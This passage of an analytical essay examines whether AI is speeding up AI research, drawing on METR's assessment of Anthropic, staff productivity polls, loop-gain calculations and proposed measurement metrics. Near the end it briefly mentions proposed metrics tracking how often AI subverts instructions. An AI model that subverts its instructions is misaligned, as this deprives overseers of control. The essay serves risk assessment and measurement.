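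AI's share of the acceleration was probably much smaller at first. METR thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's contribution has grown since. This makes the year's average hard to interpret. If the other causes have continued at full strength while AI's contribution grew, the pace in October 2026 should be higher than the average. If they have faded, AI may only have replaced them. METR lists recent increases in some growth rates as one reason its estimate might be too low.

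AI has so far contributed mainly as an assistant. Anthropic told METR that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". The AI-driven part of the acceleration therefore comes from people working faster, which matters for extrapolation because a company with a fixed staff can gain only so much this way. Further gains would require AI to take over whole projects.

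### Why the staff surveys count for little

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures than METR did. In informal Slack polls, which they answered with emoji reactions, their average answer in October was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work. That is double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

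METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and faster individual work doesn't speed up a company by the same factor, since experiments still need chips and may produce nothing useful. People may also shift towards tasks that AI makes easy, so a large gain on today's tasks can overstate the gain on the tasks they would have done without AI.

METR had raised similar objections in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk (METR, 2026). It criticised the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

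According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold productivity gain from AI, taken literally, would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance if its technical employees could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings, writing and thinking. The essay describes this as very unlikely, and says that evidence for it would radically bring forward its forecast of when advanced AI will arrive.

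Code output gives a less subjective check, though it still requires strong assumptions. Thomas Kwa of METR started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that, if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

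The polls and the code figures are compatible with a doubling of Anthropic's overall pace, as METR says, but they could also fit a much smaller increase. The case for acceleration therefore depends mainly on the benchmark trend and the evidence Anthropic withheld.

### A slow baseline and other developers

A ratio of 1.9 could reflect either fast recent progress or slow earlier progress. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If the normal growth rate was 20% higher than the one METR measured for that period, the ratio falls to about 1.6.

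METR tried including models from all developers, which lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations for the difference that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its capabilities, in which case the 1.9 probably includes some catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would distort a comparison that mixes them. The choice of estimate matters because a 40% increase is less than half of a 90% increase.

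Even a reliable estimate for Anthropic wouldn't establish that the whole industry had accelerated, because other companies may use AI less effectively or have less capable internal models. The public ECI, which takes the best score from any company, has stayed close to its trend line since 2024. This could change when companies release the models they now use internally, so the public and internal trends don't yet contradict each other.

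The AECI shares the bias towards checkable tasks described earlier, so it may exaggerate the growth of the abilities that matter for research. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. According to METR, however, AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in what models can do in practice.

### Bottlenecks that METR didn't find

METR looked for anything that might stop capabilities from advancing in the next 12 months, including limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data. It found no strong diminishing returns and no evidence of a significant bottleneck, and concluded that there is a significant risk of further acceleration.

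This finding is weaker than it may seem, because METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it isn't confident in its final assessment. A year is also a short time to test the limits described earlier. Anthropic could see no shortage of compute for experiments today and still face one after much more automation.

The finding counts against the strictest version of the compute objection, which holds that extra research labour achieves almost nothing without extra experiments. If METR is right about the role of AI, AI labour has already made a noticeable difference, though perhaps partly by making better use of the available experiments.

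### The redactions

Readers can't check most of this reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed evidence includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it, but it couldn't overrule Anthropic.

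Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its responsible scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate, which would increase the risks that worry METR. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said of AI's effect on research that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

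His argument is strongest for specific research methods. It is less clear why every useful estimate of growth has to stay secret, because a figure for how much faster algorithms are improving needn't reveal how to improve them. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had commercial reasons to appear to be progressing quickly and to hide how it had sped up.

Zvi reads METR as implying that the withheld evidence makes a stronger case than the published benchmark trend. That may be true, but METR says that much of the withheld evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them. With access to all the evidence, outsiders could judge those interpretations, though they might still not reach a precise answer.

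METR disclosed some possible pressures on its own judgement. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. It also denied a few of METR's requests for data.

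McCandlish said on 5 November that the company would publish in the following weeks its own analysis of the speed of progress. A breakdown of the acceleration by cause and by month would be useful, because it could show whether AI's contribution grew as the effects of hiring and other changes faded.

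## How strong the feedback is

AI can double the pace of progress without starting a process that sustains itself. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that meeting it requires capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it might be about to meet this definition, and Cotra thinks it already has. But the threshold only concerns speed, so a company could pass it and still slow down as soon as it stopped adding people and chips.

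### Loop gain

Whether progress sustains itself depends on how much a gain in capability speeds up research and how much a speedup in research raises capability. The product of these two effects is the loop gain, which plays the same role as the number of new neutrons per neutron in Yudkowsky's reactor example.

Suppose each extra ECI point lets a developer do 10% more research, and each 1% of extra research eventually adds 0.05 points. The loop gain is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. A lucky discovery worth four points then leads to two more points, which lead to one more, and so on. If each point instead allows 24% more research, the loop gain is 1.2 and every round adds more than the last.

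| Round | Extra ECI points, loop gain 0.5 | Extra ECI points, loop gain 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 8.3 |
| Total so far | 7.75 | 30 |

The total never exceeds eight points with a gain of 0.5, but with a gain of 1.2 it keeps growing until one of the two responses changes.

A loop gain below 1 still amplifies progress from other causes, as r below 1 did in the earlier examples with growing compute. If new chips and staff would add a certain number of points a year by themselves, feedback eventually multiplies that number by 1/(1 − G), where G is the loop gain. (When AI does all the research on fixed chips, G is simply r.)

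### What can weaken the loop

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists at METR and several universities, build the loop in stages, starting from the Jones equation, adding AI capability as an input to research, and then adding possible obstacles. Each arrow in their diagrams stands for an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it.

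Any of these elasticities could change over time. Shortages of human labour, chips or data could weaken parts of the loop, so a gain above 1 this year could fall below 1 next year.

AI will probably also help with some algorithms more than others, which could make growth speed up and then stall. If a training run has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, the run will always need at least half as much compute as before. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models cheaper to run, and less with new model designs.

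Their appendix considers an extreme form of scale dependence:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is software efficiency and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further has no effect until the developer buys more chips. The loop gain falls to zero at that point. Past software progress depended heavily on scale, but developers may have found techniques that need scale because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others.

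Another stage adds the loops in which revenue from better models pays for chips and data. In principle, they could sustain acceleration even if software never improved. Cunningham and colleagues leave these loops out of their numerical estimate, partly because they are slower.

### A first estimate of the gain

To estimate the loop gain, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers:

- The return to research is about 1, because software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year.
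- The ECI rises about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e, or 2.7. They assume that better software raises it as much as more training compute does.
- The increase in research effort from one more ECI point is almost unknown.

They therefore calculate how large the third number would have to be for the loop gain to reach 1. One more point would have to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

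For comparison, they look at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time found no clear benefit to engineers from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported in spring 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which gives a loop gain of roughly 0.6. The true value should be lower, because the fourfold figure is very probably too high.

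The other two inputs are also less certain than the calculation suggests. A rise of 6.5 points per factor of e is 15 points for ten times the compute, whereas the Llama families gave about nine. The higher figure comes from a regression across many models, which may credit compute with software improvements that arrived at the same time. On the other hand, Epoch AI's central estimate of software progress is tenfold a year, not threefold. The loop gain at 9% a point depends on both choices:

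| | 15 ECI points from ten times the effective compute | 9 ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency grows threefold a year | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.2 | 0.7 |

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note about the paper, METR researchers Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

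The paper also describes a way to estimate the third number from spending. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, 1% more AI labour should raise research effort by 1% times AI labour's share of the budget, or 0.1% if that share is 10%. Older estimates imply that one ECI point is worth about 15–30% more AI workers. At a 10% share, each point would then raise research effort by 1.5–3%, and the loop gain would be 0.1 to 0.2. For the loop gain to reach 1, AI labour would have to take up at least half of the budget.

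This method avoids surveys, but no company has published the share of its research compute used to run coding models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its share had grown 100-fold in six months, which could mean growth from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. The estimate of what a point is worth is also doubtful, because it combines two studies that used different tasks and models. Some research may also be impossible for weaker AI workers, however many there are.

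### Naam's gap between benchmarks and research

Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That implies a loop gain of 0.1 to 0.2, the same range the spending method gives for a 10% share. He still expects very fast progress and acknowledges that he may be underestimating AI, as earlier forecasters did.

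Much of his case rests on a comparison between benchmarks and real research at OpenAI:

1. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could do 80% of coding tasks that take a person three hours.
2. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, five more ECI points double the time horizon. From their ECI scores, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer flagship.
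3. OpenAI has published how often its models completed internal research tasks, grouped by how long a person would need. Even on tasks of less than 15 minutes, they succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. He puts the 80% horizon at roughly 15 minutes for January to July, with July much like the rest.
4. Four hours is 16 times as long as 15 minutes. Eleven hours, which is also what the *AI 2027* scenario forecast for July, is 44 times as long.

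An AI doing research by itself would have to carry out long chains of such tasks. If it succeeded at 80% of 15-minute steps and nobody corrected its mistakes, it would complete two hours of work without a failure only 17% of the time.

Naam acknowledges that the tasks aren't directly comparable. His choice of axis also makes the gap look larger than it may be. By his conversion rule, a 16-fold difference in task length is four doublings, or 20 ECI points, which is about a year and a half of progress at the recent public rate. The 44-fold difference is about two years. His follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the gap is widening, whereas a constant lag would only delay forecasts based on benchmarks.

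The size of the gap also depends on the choice of an 80% success rate. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, a model with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes had a 50% horizon of four hours. If success falls more slowly with length in messy research than on METR's tasks, the gap would be much smaller at 50%.

Neither task length nor the ECI measures the loop gain. The length of task AI can complete without help measures how independently it can work, but most of today's feedback comes from people working with AI. A model that needs a correction on one task in five can still save its user a lot of time. The OpenAI data are good evidence that AI isn't close to replacing researchers, but they don't show how much faster research becomes when the model improves.

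### What the productivity figures measure

METR tried to measure this speed-up directly with randomised trials. In the first trial, run in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. That result is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from a follow-up study that newer models speed developers up materially. It also concludes that this kind of trial no longer works well.

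Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten one-hour tasks and doesn't affect the others, saving 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving is only 14%.

Many developers also run several AI agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. If three agents each take 90 minutes on a task that a person could do in an hour, every task looks slower, but the developer finishes twice as many in the same time.

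Anthropic's code figures have the opposite bias. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The growth began when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and steepened when models could work alone for longer. Claude's share of the code, more than 80%, is an even weaker measure of speed. If engineers used to spend a fifth of their time typing code and AI now does 80% of that, it saves them 16% of their time, minus the time they spend reviewing its code.

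A measure closer to research is the share of projects that Claude leads. Anthropic put this at 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to rate the work. Naam points out that in Anthropic's chart, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks but completed none autonomously. A higher share needn't speed up progress proportionally, because some of the projects Claude leads may be ones nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing.

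The results are more impressive on well-defined optimisation problems, such as making training code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given eight to 40 hours, although they did poorly on complex debugging. These speed-ups directly benefit research, but AI is also most likely to reach a low limit on this kind of problem.

Research judgement may matter more in the long run. In Anthropic's tests of how to continue a research project, Claude Mythos Preview's decisions beat those of human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Better decisions would make each experiment more valuable, but a test of single decisions can't measure how much sooner a whole project would succeed.

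### From faster tasks to faster progress

Cotra estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of capability growth. Since growth in training compute hasn't sped up, software would have to be improving more than twice as fast as before. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate and about AI's share of the acceleration.

Better software requires both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't change, labour has to increase by the square of the increase in software progress, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. She guesses that after several months the necessary gain in labour is about tenfold.

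The same steps explain why a large gain on individual tasks leads to a smaller gain in capability growth. A researcher who codes ten times as fast does less than ten times the labour, because coding is only part of the job. Even ten times the labour produces only about three times the software progress and about twice the capability growth.

She notes that the tenfold figure is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement isn't strong evidence, because the figure depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If that weight were one-third instead of one-half, a threefold increase in software progress would require 27 times the labour.

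The estimated loop gain of 0.6 assumes that research effort rises in proportion to engineers' reported productivity. If labour counts for half of the input to research, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, and the loop gain falls to about 0.3.

### How the November evidence changes the estimates

Cunningham et al. and Naam both published in September 2026, before METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Lifland et al. calculate from METR's report that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast.

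If the pace had settled at that level, the formula 1/(1 − G) would give a loop gain of about 0.4. METR's wider range for the acceleration, from 1.3 to 3 times, gives loop gains from about 0.2 to 0.6 if AI supplies 80% of the acceleration across that range. Naam's loop gain of 0.1 to 0.2 would imply a speed-up of only 1.1 to 1.25 times, so the November estimate suggests that his figure was too low, at least for Anthropic. The November estimate is compatible with a loop gain somewhat below the 0.6 from the September calculation.

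However, the pace probably hasn't settled, which makes the result much less reassuring, because a process with a loop gain above 1 also begins with a modest speed-up. METR thinks AI's contribution has been growing, and Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Part of this growth could come from staff learning to use existing models, which raises the pace for a while without making the next model any more helpful than the last.

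The staff polls suggest that each point still helps about as much as before. Reported productivity rose from four times in spring to 12 times in October. At its recent pace of about 27 points a year, Anthropic would gain 13 or 14 points in that half year, so each point added about 8% to reported productivity. That is slightly less than the 9% in the September calculation and well below the 15% threshold. However, the polls are weak evidence, and they asked different questions.

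Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports another objection, that Anthropic's capability growth seems to come from compute spending that is growing even faster. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But if Anthropic also bought more chips for experiments and AI workers, some of the acceleration came from outside the feedback loop, unless revenue from earlier models paid for the chips.

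People also disagree about how the loop gain will change. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years because they could practise on problems whose answers computers can check. He calculates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed could do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reply that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. Patel's argument is mostly about the first response, from capability to research, and theirs is about the second, from research to capability. The loop gain could rise or fall depending on which response changes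 faster.

### Measuring the gain directly

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Several would supply numbers for the loop gain:

| Metric | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI on research | How much AI raises research output |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work still needs people |
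| Number of researchers | Growth in human effort |
| Division of compute between uses | Growth in experiments and AI labour |
| Capital share of research spending | AI labour's share of the budget |

Capital spending would need to be broken down further, because it covers chips for training and experiments as well as those that run AI workers. Other metrics in the proposal, such as how often AI makes high-stakes decisions or subverts instructions, concern human oversight and wouldn't help to estimate the gain. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive figures to governments confidentially, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals.

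Most of these metrics track how much AI does, whereas the loop gain depends on how much more research the next model makes possible. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask for a randomised trial of extra capability. A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same compute budgets. Nobody would have to work without AI, which would also reduce the problem that spoiled METR's trials. If a model five ECI points better doubled a team's output, each point would add 15% to output, which is the threshold. If it raised output by 40%, each point would add 7%, which is below the threshold.

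Measuring the second response requires its own experiment, like the trials with randomly chosen budgets described earlier, which are expensive. Varying only the amount of AI labour would cost less, and the cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Companies would have to repeat these measurements with each new model, because both responses can change between models.
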